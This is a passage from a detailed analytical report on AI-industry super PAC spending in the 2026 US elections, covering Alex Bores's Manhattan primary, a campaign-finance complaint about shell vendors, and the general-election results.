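Critics thought the attack was hypocritical because Leading the Future's launch announcement had named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, as a supporter. Bores said that the network's backers had profited from the ICE contract and were using the money to attack him over the contract. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not to Think Big, and the filings support Vlasto on this narrow point. But the network had used Lonsdale's name to show how much support it had, so critics could fairly cite it too.

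Two current and three former Palantir employees also called the campaign opportunistic, according to a summary of Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. Several saw it as more a fight within the technology industry than an argument about immigration. In early February the network released another social media ad, this one criticizing Bores for taking donations from Palantir employees.

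### How Bores and Public First responded

Bores admitted that being named as a target rattled him at first. But within hours he was using it to raise money on X, asking for contributions from anyone who didn't want "Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy." At a workshop in Washington the same day, he said he was just forwarding the network's threats to his constituents. His campaign came to see the attention as a net benefit because it set him apart from better-known rivals such as Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer famous for criticizing Trump.

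In the last quarter of 2025, Bores raised about $420,000 from donors connected to AI safety groups and another $364,000 from employees of major AI companies. Some of them would have given anyway, because he already sponsored the RAISE Act, and the quarter began several weeks before the network named him as a target. But his supporters did use the attacks in their appeals. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, told readers that the industry was trying to crush him to scare others out of standing up to it.

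A week before the vote, in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) called the spending against him "a credential" and said he welcomed it. He argued that if he won, other politicians would see that they could survive such a campaign. This was a good way to interest national donors, but it also made a loss more damaging, because his opponents could then conclude that politicians could not survive one.

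Public First joined in February. Its Jobs and Democracy committee released its first advertisement days after Anthropic announced its $20 million gift. Like the attacks on Bores, the advertisement relied on Democratic voters' dislike of Trump's allies. It said that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat and that Bores was the only candidate who had stood up to them before.

Other groups followed, including You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and a smaller one called Dream NYC.

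A Leading the Future spokesperson later said that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. But filings show that Think Big had already spent about $1.3 million against Bores by the middle of February, when Public First's advertisement appeared. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress has made a better version of the argument, that Anthropic's support for state AI laws led its competitors to create Leading the Future. That may explain why the network exists, but Think Big was still the first to buy advertisements in Manhattan.

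### Counting the money

Bores's supporters started later but eventually spent more than twice as much as Think Big. Jobs and Democracy had spent only $484,000 by March 5, according to *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an online tracker. The later figures below come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, Transformer, and Think Big's FEC report on its early June spending. The last figure for Bores's supporters is from Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

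| | Think Big, against Bores | AI-linked groups, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | $118,350 | None |
| May 22, 2026 | $3.7 million | $2.5 million (Jobs and Democracy only) |
| Around the start of June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| June 8 | $6.5 million | – |
| Final | $8.2 million | About $19 million |

About $13.5 million of the support for Bores and half of the money against him came in roughly the last three weeks. For most of the campaign, the gap between the two sides' totals was much smaller than it was at the end.

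Press reports give different totals for the race, partly because they were published while reports of last-minute purchases were still reaching the FEC. On the eve of the primary, Michigan Public put combined spending at more than $15 million. On election night, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cited Politico's count of roughly $8 million against Bores and $18 million for him. Three days later, Rogelberg gave figures of $8 million against him and $19 million for him, for a total of $27 million.

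Most of the remaining difference comes from which groups each figure includes. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only Leading the Future and Public First. Subtracting Think Big's share leaves about $13.1 million from Public First. Rogelberg's $19 million also includes other groups that supported Bores, such as Larsen's, which would account for the other $6 million.

The $10 million in Bores's headline is the amount he said the network had pledged to spend against him. Think Big spent nearly $2 million less than that. Leading the Future said its opponents had spent $21 million supporting Bores, somewhat more than the press counts, but it didn't show how it reached that number. The spending totals also exclude donations to Bores's own campaign, including those from employees of AI companies.

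Rogelberg also inaccurately attributes the $27 million to two AI companies. No public record shows OpenAI paying for any of it, Anthropic says its gifts cannot be used in elections, and Larsen made his fortune in cryptocurrency.

Outside groups spent more than $39 million in total, according to Campbell and Wuthmann. That includes $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave to a super PAC supporting Lasher, who had once worked for him. If the AI-linked groups spent $27 million, only about $2 million came from other sources.

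### The vote on June 23

With 98 percent of the ballot scanners reporting, Lasher had 39 percent of the vote, Bores 35 percent, Schlossberg 11 percent, Nina Schwalbe 7 percent and Conway 6 percent. Lasher had been an aide to Nadler, who endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026). Hochul and the city comptroller, Mark Levine, also supported him.

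The two leading candidates differed little on AI. Axios reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, and Rogelberg wrote that Lasher promised to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken a strong interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children.

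### Did the attacks backfire?

After Bores lost, The New Republic wrote that an AI super PAC had spent millions to keep him out of Congress. The margin was small enough that the attacks could have decided the primary. They did if they persuaded just over 2% of voters to choose Lasher instead of Bores. ICE was also a more damaging subject than AI in such a Democratic district, and Think Big raised it five months before the vote, when few people knew anything else about Bores.

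But viewers also saw a great deal of advertising for Bores. His outside supporters spent about $19 million, while Think Big spent $8.2 million. Adding Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher to Think Big's total brings it to about $18 million, nearly as much as Bores's supporters spent. The comparison is rough, since an attack on Bores could also help the six other candidates.

Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, argues that the network helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Michigan Public's report before the vote likewise found that the advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. Bores finished well ahead of Schlossberg, whose family name was far better known. Calvin also pointed out that the network didn't celebrate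 the result, which he took as a sign that its leaders knew they weren't responsible for it.

The rise in the polls is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any state legislator starts a race for Congress with low support, and those who become serious candidates rise as voters get to know them. Bores also had other advantages. He told The Nation (2026) that Time magazine had put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI, which The Nation attributed to his bill, not to the attacks. The New York State AFL-CIO, the state's main federation of labor unions, supported him. The network could have believed it had won and still kept quiet, because boasting about defeating a popular local Democrat would have made it more enemies.

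There is better evidence that the attacks helped Bores indirectly, by bringing in money. Brad Carson of Public First had said that his group existed partly to reassure candidates who feared attacks from Leading the Future, so it had a strong reason to support the first candidate to face them. It would probably have supported the sponsor of the RAISE Act anyway, but perhaps not with $13 million. Public First's nonprofit also raised $20 million in a ten-day period that included the primary, and its organizers told Axios that this reflected a backlash against the attacks. The organizers had an interest in saying so, and their claim can't be checked with the donors, who are anonymous.

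Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for several technology companies, said early on that naming Bores as a target "elevated him above the field," but that this would not help him if he then lost the primary because of millions of dollars in attack ads. The attention may have helped Bores pull away from the minor candidates while the ICE advertisements hurt him with voters deciding between him and Lasher. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit a race in which the attacks had no effect.

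The polls don't show how the attacks affected Bores's support. In March each network gave Transformer a poll. *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Bores led in Public First's poll but not in Leading the Future's. Such disagreement is unsurprising because groups usually release private polls when the results help them. Ballotpedia placed Bores, Lasher, Schlossberg and Conway at the front of the field in April, but that doesn't show whose support was changing or why. To measure the effect of the attacks, a pollster would have needed to compare similar voters who had and hadn't seen them.

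Local politics is a simpler explanation for Lasher's victory. Nadler, the retiring congressman, had chosen him as his successor, and the governor supported him. Lasher represented the Upper West Side, which Nadler had represented for more than three decades, while Bores's Assembly district was on the East Side. City & State listed the West Side first among the night's winners, ahead of Bloomberg and OpenAI. Rogelberg also wrote that observers had expected Lasher to win, which makes it hard to argue that Think Big took the seat from Bores.

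AI policy probably changed few votes. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI's importance had grown more than any other issue's, but it still ranked only 29th out of 39. The survey was national, and Manhattan voters had heard far more about AI regulation than most. But the two leading candidates had supported the same law, so even voters who cared only about AI had little reason to prefer one over the other.

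The local explanation is the most convincing of the three, although it explains Lasher's strength better than Bores's. Bores, a second-term legislator without a famous name, took 35 percent of the vote against a candidate with all those endorsements, probably in large part because of the fight over AI. He might well have finished further behind without Leading the Future's campaign against him.

Even if the network did defeat Bores, it gained little in congressional votes, because Lasher was likely to vote on AI much as Bores would have. But a member who votes for regulation is less of a problem for the industry than one who writes the bills and persuades colleagues to support them. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion." Lasher won without Public First's help and had other priorities.

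## May 2026 onwards: the complaint about hidden payments

Public records largely showed who was behind American Mission's advertisements for Laurie Buckhout. The committee's report to the FEC listed the sponsor, the candidate, the date, the amount ($509,067) and the company it paid, Summit Ridge Media Group. But Summit Ridge had no website, no known office and almost no history.

On May 5, 2026, the nonprofit Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC about Summit Ridge and a similar company. The complaint alleged that American Mission and Think Big, the network's committees for Republican and Democratic races, were using the two companies to hide whom they were really paying.

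### What the payee's name is for

Committees enter the payee's name and address on the FEC's form. On June 11, for example, Leading the Future's Democratic committee, Think Big, reported paying Lantern Production Consultants $54,868.52 for direct mail. Lantern's address was a rented mailbox in Sparks, Nevada.

An established agency's name would have told the public more. Most political consultants work for only one party, so the name can reveal which side is behind an advertisement. Outsiders can also use it to check whether a super PAC and a candidate's campaign share a consultant, which can be evidence of illegal coordination, and whether the people running a committee are paying their own businesses. Zac Moffatt, who helps run the network, co-founded the consulting firm Targeted Victory and recently took a senior post at its parent company, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy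 at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. There's no evidence that either firm received money through Summit Ridge or Lantern, but the two committees' reports didn't rule it out.

If a committee pays a new company and that company pays the agency, the FEC report lists only the new company, though everything else in the report can be accurate.

The Buckhout payment is easy to trace back through the lead committee to Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, but the record doesn't show where the money went after Summit Ridge. The table of payments in the complaint doesn't name a candidate, but its entry for February 11 matches the amount and date that American Mission reported for Buckhout. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, used Google's public archive of political advertising to find other videos from the network, but the archive lists the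 committees as the advertisers and doesn't show who made or placed the advertisements.

### The two companies

| | American Mission | Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| Company it paid | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | Lantern Production Consultants LLC |
| Company formed | Delaware, October 30, 2025 | Delaware, October 30, 2025 |
| Company's address | Mail center in Reno, Nevada | Mailbox store in Sparks, Nevada |
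| Paid to the company by late April 2026 | $4.15 million | $6.50 million |
| Share of the committee's spending | 95% | 97% |
| Paid to the company by late October 2026 | $17.4 million | $21.3 million |
| Company's other known clients | American Mission Florida | None |

The complaint names the two super PACs and their treasurers: Britney Gonzalez of American Mission and Josh Vlasto of Think Big. Vlasto is the network's other leader. The complaint doesn't accuse the lead committee, the donors or the companies.

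According to Campaign Legal Center, both super PACs bought all their campaign advertising through these companies. Think Big also reported paying Lantern for polling, research, text messages and several kinds of consulting. A firm only a few months old is unlikely to have done all of that itself. (The complaint puts American Mission's share at 94.4 percent, but that leaves out about $30,000 in overhead that it also paid to Summit Ridge.)

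Some of Think Big's payments appear to cover other firms' bills. It paid Lantern $20,025 for "strategy consulting" three times, and $266,025 and $170,025 for polling. It also reported a "payment processing fee" of $25. The simplest explanation is that Lantern, or someone behind it, was passing on round-number invoices and adding a $25 bank transfer fee. That supports the claim that other vendors did the work, but not necessarily the claim that hiding them was illegal.

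The complaint's one substantial error is counting Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice, which raises the donors' total from about $75 million to more than $125 million. The mistake is unrelated to the payments to the two companies, but Koltai repeated the higher figure in November.

Campaign Legal Center's totals soon went out of date. In October, Sledge reported that the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, gives separate amounts for Summit Ridge and Lantern that add up to $38.7 million, more than three and a half times the amount in the complaint. That total excludes whatever Summit Ridge received from American Mission Florida, the network's state committee, which reports to Florida and not to the FEC.

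The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, says the lead committee also hides its communications and strategy consultants by paying them through a company called Prusik Partners. The complaint doesn't cover those payments.

### Whether the arrangement is illegal

Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. On a literal reading, American Mission complied by naming Summit Ridge, the vendor it paid. The dispute is over when a committee must also name the firms its vendor pays.

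In 1983, the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list the firms its media consultant hired. The commission relied on the facts that the consultant was a separate entity, shared no staff with the campaign, had negotiated its contract with the campaign at arm's length, and expected to have other clients.

Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail this test. Its strongest evidence is that neither company appears to have worked for anyone outside the network or looked for other business. Its evidence that they aren't independent of the super PACs is more circumstantial. The companies formed in the same state on the same day, used mail centers in neighboring cities and served two committees of one network, so they probably had the same organizers. But Campaign Legal Center concedes that the public record doesn't show who runs them or whether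 they have any employees.

In earlier cases the FEC had more evidence. Woody Jenkins, a Republican who ran for the Senate from Louisiana in 1996, paid for automated phone calls through his media consultant, who had nothing to do with the calls. Jenkins admitted doing this to hide his campaign's use of a firm with ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consultant to pay an Iowa state senator for his support, because they believed state rules barred him from taking the money. Steve Stockman's congressional campaign paid a firm that a campaign official had started and that worked out of the campaign's headquarters. The FEC settled with all three campaigns.

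Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* recounts a complaint the group filed around the same time against Lead Left, a super PAC that advertised in Democratic primaries. Campaign Legal Center found that Lead Left's treasurer had incorporated one of the two companies the super PAC paid. No one has publicly identified a comparable link between the network's staff and the two companies the network paid.

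Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. It had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal, according to Bot Mutiny. The super PACs could reasonably argue that Summit Ridge and Lantern are general contractors, which take responsibility for a whole campaign and hire specialists to carry it out. The Mondale opinion would then allow the super PACs to name only the contractor.

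Other campaigns have used this arrangement. Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign spent tens of millions of dollars through companies that acted as general contractors, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A separate company can also have a lawful purpose. For example, Romney's campaign and the super PAC supporting him weren't allowed to work together, so members of a polling firm that worked for the campaign used a separate company to poll for the super PAC.

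The most helpful precedent for the network is a complaint about much larger sums. Campaign Legal Center (2022) alleged that Donald Trump's 2020 campaign and related committees had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars in payments behind two firms, one of which campaign officials had apparently created. Three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss the complaint. They thought a committee had to disclose whom its vendor paid only if the vendor was "merely a conduit" for someone else's money. They also called the rules uncertain and pointed out that Campaign Legal Center had asked the FEC to expand them. Campaign Legal Center sued over the dismissal, and the lawsuit was still pending when the group filed its complaint about the AI super PACs.

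Even that narrower test might not protect the network. Summit Ridge was a conduit if it only received money and forwarded it to firms that American Mission had chosen, but it was probably a contractor if it hired those firms and managed their work. The companies' contracts and bank records would settle much of this, but the FEC would have to open an investigation to get them.

The vendors may have had ordinary business reasons to avoid being named. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, told Sledge that they might not "want to be identified in FEC reports." A firm could lose other clients by working for an unpopular industry or for a network that supports both parties. Such reasons would make the arrangement less sinister, but they wouldn't be a legal defense, any more than Jenkins's wish to avoid embarrassment was.

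### No quorum

The FEC had only two of the four commissioners it needs when it received the complaint, so it could not require the super PACs to explain the payments before the election.

The complaint was still pending on December 7, 2026. Greenwood (2026) reported that morning, in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, that senators expected to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. If confirmed, they would join two Democrats on the FEC, and all four members would have to agree before the commission could investigate. The three commissioners who voted to dismiss the Trump complaint have left, and the nominees may see the question differently.

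The FEC has also built up a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases since April 2025. About a third of them are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, which gives the commission a reason to take older cases first. It has until the end of 2030 to seek penalties over American Mission's first payment to Summit Ridge, made in December 2025.

### Build American AI's secrets

Summit Ridge and Lantern obscure where the super PACs' money went. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, can also keep its donors secret, and it doesn't file the itemized reports that let Campaign Legal Center find the two companies. Reporters have learned about some of its methods only because contractors approached the wrong person or left traces online.

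In May, Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, described in Wired how marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI was a threat. Lorenz was one of the people they approached. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) called the resulting posts undisclosed advertisements and said that some of the influencers were "left-of-center."

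The week before, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had reported that a contractor for Build American AI was using a platform of AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had apparently used the platform "without our knowledge" and that it had stopped working with the vendor. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check because Build American AI doesn't have to publish an up-to-date list of its vendors.

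Lorenz and Johnston later linked the nonprofit to two anonymous accounts on X. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" and boasted of trying to sabotage data centers. If supporters of the industry ran the account, they presumably wanted to make critics look dangerous.

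It isn't clear who ordered or paid for the posts. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* accuses the network in its headline of funding them, but its text says only that the accounts had ties to "people connected to" the super PAC. Obsolete's account includes no reply from the network to this report, and the reply about the "journalists" concerned a different episode.

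### Public First's donors

The same question about donors applies to Public First, the rival network, where more of the anonymous money pays for campaign advertising. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had given the network's three super PACs $24.3 million by early November, according to the FEC filings that Koltai examined. If Public First Action has followed Anthropic's ban on using the company's gifts in elections, that money came from other donors, and the public doesn't know who nearly all of them are.

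Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Leading the Future's super PACs do name their donors. It argues that disclosure would let the public judge who is influencing elections, even if Public First's cause is AI safety rather than cleaner politics. Campaign Legal Center has also criticized both sides. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, which it published in September 2026, includes both Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors in a small group that it says is spending money to "buy political influence."

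Public First Action's secrecy about its donors is generally legal, unlike the payments to Summit Ridge and Lantern. A restored FEC could investigate the two companies under existing law, but Congress would probably have to change the law for the public to learn who paid for most of Public First's advertising.

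## July to November 2026: the general election

At the end of June, Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in its main account, while the three super PACs of the rival Public First network had about $2.1 million in cash combined. Axios wrote that the biggest spending might still be to come. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, said it would keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions."

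The network spent about $10 million on the general election, little more than a third of what it had spent on primaries. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) credits the $10 million figure to WIRED, which also found that most of the money went to safe seats. Other counts support the figure. The network's total for the whole election rose from just over $28 million in early September (Sludge, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, 2026) to $37.6 million at the end.

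### How little went to contested seats

Sledge counted $7.4 million in spending on general election races by October 26. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) put the two main networks' combined spending at $50.7 million in the primaries and $8.5 million in the general election. Five percent of that $59.2 million total would be about $3 million.

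Sledge used independent race ratings to decide which races were contested. Molly White's tracker also uses ratings, and White's *Election results* defines a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it "Toss-up" or "Lean," but not if it was rated "Likely" or "Solid." The ratings are as of October 20 for the Senate and October 23 for the House.

A seat can be safe when a group buys its advertisements and competitive by late October. Fox News called Montana's 1st District reliably Republican in April, when the network pledged money for Aaron Flint there. The race was still too close to call on the morning after the general election.

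### Data centers and public opinion

Polls had shown since 2025 that most Americans were wary of AI, but few had ranked it among their main concerns. Data centers, which house the computers that run AI, made AI a local issue. Seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their own area, according to a Gallup poll cited in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). In a CNN poll that September, more than 75 percent of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI.

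More than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centers by late September, according to an Absecon Group analysis reported in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, had welcomed data centers when he was lieutenant governor, but in the Senate he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need.

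On November 3, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. This is better evidence of public opinion than any candidate's defeat, because the measures concerned data centers rather than a politician or a party. However, opponents probably got such measures onto the ballot mainly where they expected to win. The building trades unions, whose members work on many data center projects, still supported the projects, according to PBS.

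According to Sledge, the super PACs spent little because they had realized how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

The network's advertisements rarely mentioned AI, so AI's unpopularity wouldn't have made the advertisements themselves less persuasive. An opponent could still tell voters who had paid for them. That would do little harm in a safe seat, but in a close race it could lose the candidate more votes than the advertisements gained.

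This doesn't explain why Public First also cut back. It favored stronger rules for AI, as most voters did, and had spent about $23 million on primaries. By late October, the two networks together had spent $8.5 million on the general election, so Public First had spent at most that much. Voters may have disliked money from any AI group, whatever its policies, but both networks probably had other reasons for cutting back.

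### Other reasons to hold back

The network may have preferred sure winners, as it had in most of the primaries. "The goal may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress," Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast, adding that a few members who can stop regulation may be as useful as members who can pass laws. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) described a similar strategy of giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners, which rewards loyalty and raises a group's win rate.

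A few friendly members of Congress could help block a strict federal AI law, but overriding state AI laws, the network's main goal, would take far more votes. Members from safe seats were useful for that goal mainly because they were likely to stay in Congress for years.

Contested seats were also poor value. Half a million dollars had made the network the largest outside spender in Laurie Buckhout's primary, but the same amount would hardly have been noticeable in the fall.

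Close races also decide which party controls Congress, and a group that wants allies in both parties risks making enemies by taking sides in them, as the White House's reaction to the network showed in 2025. The same considerations applied to Public First, so they explain both networks' behavior better than AI's unpopularity does.

The network may also have been saving money for the next Congress. It had just over $20 million left after the election, according to WIRED's figures, and keeping a large unspent fund is part of the Fairshake model. But the balance alone doesn't show that the network planned to save, because it could also have found few races worth entering.

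Unpopularity probably strengthened the network's preference for primaries, where it had concentrated from the beginning. Hunt's phrase "deep bench" suggested that the network wanted to add reliable members, not fight over the majority.

### Building the Future

The network changed course late in the campaign and began to defend data centers openly. On August 31 its nonprofit, Build American AI, announced an advertising and organizing campaign that would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The nonprofit said it had about $50 million in cash, considerably more than Leading the Future had at the end of June. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the nonprofit also launched a new super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates who agreed with it and oppose those who didn't.

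The campaign made concessions to the opposition. Build American AI praised Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, for making companies pay for what they consume. Abbott had recently required data centers to cover their own infrastructure costs and had paused new grid approvals pending an audit. The industry group held up these policies as a model, so it was no longer arguing for the fewest possible rules, at least for data centers.

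Building the Future initially said it would focus on issues, not particular races. It began running advertisements in mid-October and had spent $2.5 million by early December, according to Citation Needed. The tracker lists no contributions to Building the Future, but it generally leaves transfers within the network out of a committee's receipts, so the money may have come from there.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

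The largest share of the late money went to Darline Graham, a Republican who took over her brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July after his death. American Mission and Fellowship PAC, a cryptocurrency group, had spent $924,286 supporting him, according to Citation Needed, and then supported her.

On August 25 she won the Republican nomination over Representative Ralph Norman. Her other outside help included $1 million from a group financed by solar entrepreneurs and venture capitalists, according to Inside Climate News' *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win*.

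In an August debate, Graham said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, a doctor, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website with that name. Government That Works PAC, which supported Democratic Senate candidates, used the network's spending for Graham against her in an advertisement, telling voters that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign."

South Carolina is normally safe for Republicans, but a New York Times/Siena poll published on October 28 had the candidates tied at 48 percent, and Graham lost the election.

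The morning after the vote, White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money spent on Graham. Stan put spending on her by two of the network's super PACs at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed's December total was $5.2 million. The lower figures probably leave out late reports. Spending on Graham, including before she won the nomination, made up 14 percent of the network's spending for the whole election, second only to its campaign against Alex Bores.

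The network therefore made its largest general election purchase in a race where its industry was an issue and the polls were close. This doesn't fit well with the idea that it was avoiding such races because AI was unpopular. But it had backed Graham since the summer, when her party's nomination should have been enough to win. By October it had to choose between abandoning an ally and spending more on her. Rouhandeh thought the amount had less to do with Graham than with an industry "desperate to maintain allies."

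While this race was tightening, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated the remark as an admission of failure. The headline of *Полное отсутствие понимания* (ИноСМИ, 2026), a Russian translation of the interview, presented it as criticism of the industry. The two readings differ on whether Altman was including OpenAI's side.

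Nearly all of Leading the Future's candidates had won their primaries by then, so Altman was probably not judging the group by its win rate. Congress still hadn't passed a national law, and the public had become more hostile to the industry. Altman's remark carried some weight because of Greg Brockman's donations, but the network began running Building the Future's advertisements later that month.

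### The results on November 3

Democrats won control of both chambers. The day after the election, projections gave them 255 House seats, up from 214, and 55 Senate seats (Redman, 2026, *Election Results and Today’s History*). South Carolina and Kansas were major upsets.

In White's first count, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. These groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning one. But most of the money on the losing side came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on Husted's race in Ohio alone. By White's account, Leading the Future had spent money in only two of the twelve races. It backed Graham and Buckhout, whom it had helped only in the primary, and both lost.

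The table covers the nine of those races in which White reported AI money. The amount for South Carolina is Citation Needed's later total.

| Race | AI group and amount | Candidate helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000, in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
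| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000, in the primary | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
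| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000, in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside both networks. You Can Push Back, which had backed Bores, also supported Rutinel with $977,000 in the primary.

The candidates' party predicts these results much better than their position on AI does. Seven of the eight Republicans lost, including some backed by a group that wanted strict AI rules and some backed by a group that didn't, and the only Democrat won. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cited, most Republicans backed by either side also lost.

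Two more races where the network had spent money were too close to call on November 4. One was Flint's race in Montana, where American Mission had spent $590,428 in addition to its primary spending. The other was in Arizona's 1st District, where it had supported Jay Feely before the primary.

Candidates backed by the network won safe seats, as expected. White (2026) wrote in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the two industries' super PACs were undefeated in races "they were always going to win." Ritchie Torres, whom Think Big had backed in New York, and Josh Gottheimer, whom the network had endorsed in April in New Jersey, both won seats that Cook rated "Solid" for the Democrats. The results came little more than an hour after polls closed in New Jersey, and sooner in New York.

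The network also kept spending on candidates who had won their primaries. Its total for Julia Letlow, the Republican Senate nominee in Louisiana, rose from $667,000 at the end of June to $1.2 million in December. Cook rated that seat "Solid" for the Republicans.

Results for candidates who received direct donations from AI companies' executives and employees split the same way between safe and contested seats. Citation Needed lists 20 such candidates in races without any AI super PAC spending. Of the 14 whose general election results were settled, all 11 whose party was a "Likely" or "Solid" favorite won, and the other three, all Republicans, lost. In North Carolina's Senate race, donors gave $99,500 to Roy Cooper, the Democrat, who won, and $37,000 to Michael Whatley, the Republican.

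Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races. That is plausible in South Carolina, where Andrews made data centers a central issue. But Republicans also lost in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. Two billionaire candidates who were not involved in the fight over AI, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, also lost, according to Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*. The swing to the Democrats was large enough to explain most of the defeats in the table without any backlash against AI.

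### The network after the election

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reported. Graham's defeat was a blow, but Leading the Future had stayed out of most of the races its side of the AI debate could have lost, and Public First's own candidate lost in Alabama.

Leading the Future's remaining $20 million is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Its federal super PACs had received about $76 million and had spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures, so about $18 million had gone elsewhere. The known transfers to the nonprofit and to the Florida committee explain $3.5 million of this. The rest may have paid for staff, consultants and other state work, or some of it may still be in affiliates' accounts that WIRED's figure leaves out. (Citation Needed shows the network's remaining cash as $0, which is probably a blank field.)

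In April, the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, about $64 million more than its federal super PACs received. Build American AI's $50 million makes that claim easier to believe, because the nonprofit could have held most of the difference, though some of its money may have arrived after April.

The Fairshake model also looked weaker after November. Fairshake had taken credit for defeating Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, in 2024. In 2026 Brown beat Husted despite the cryptocurrency industry's $64 million. A Fairshake spokesman said the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Brown's return gave politicians less reason to fear a similar campaign from Leading the Future.

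Leading the Future also faced a Congress in which Republicans, who had received most of its supportive spending, were in the minority. Newsweek had scored members of the previous Congress from 1, for skeptics, to 5, for boosters. Rouhandeh reported that Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. The network had supported some Democrats, mostly in safe seats, but would now need many more Democrats to pass a national law.

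## Whether the advertisements changed votes or laws

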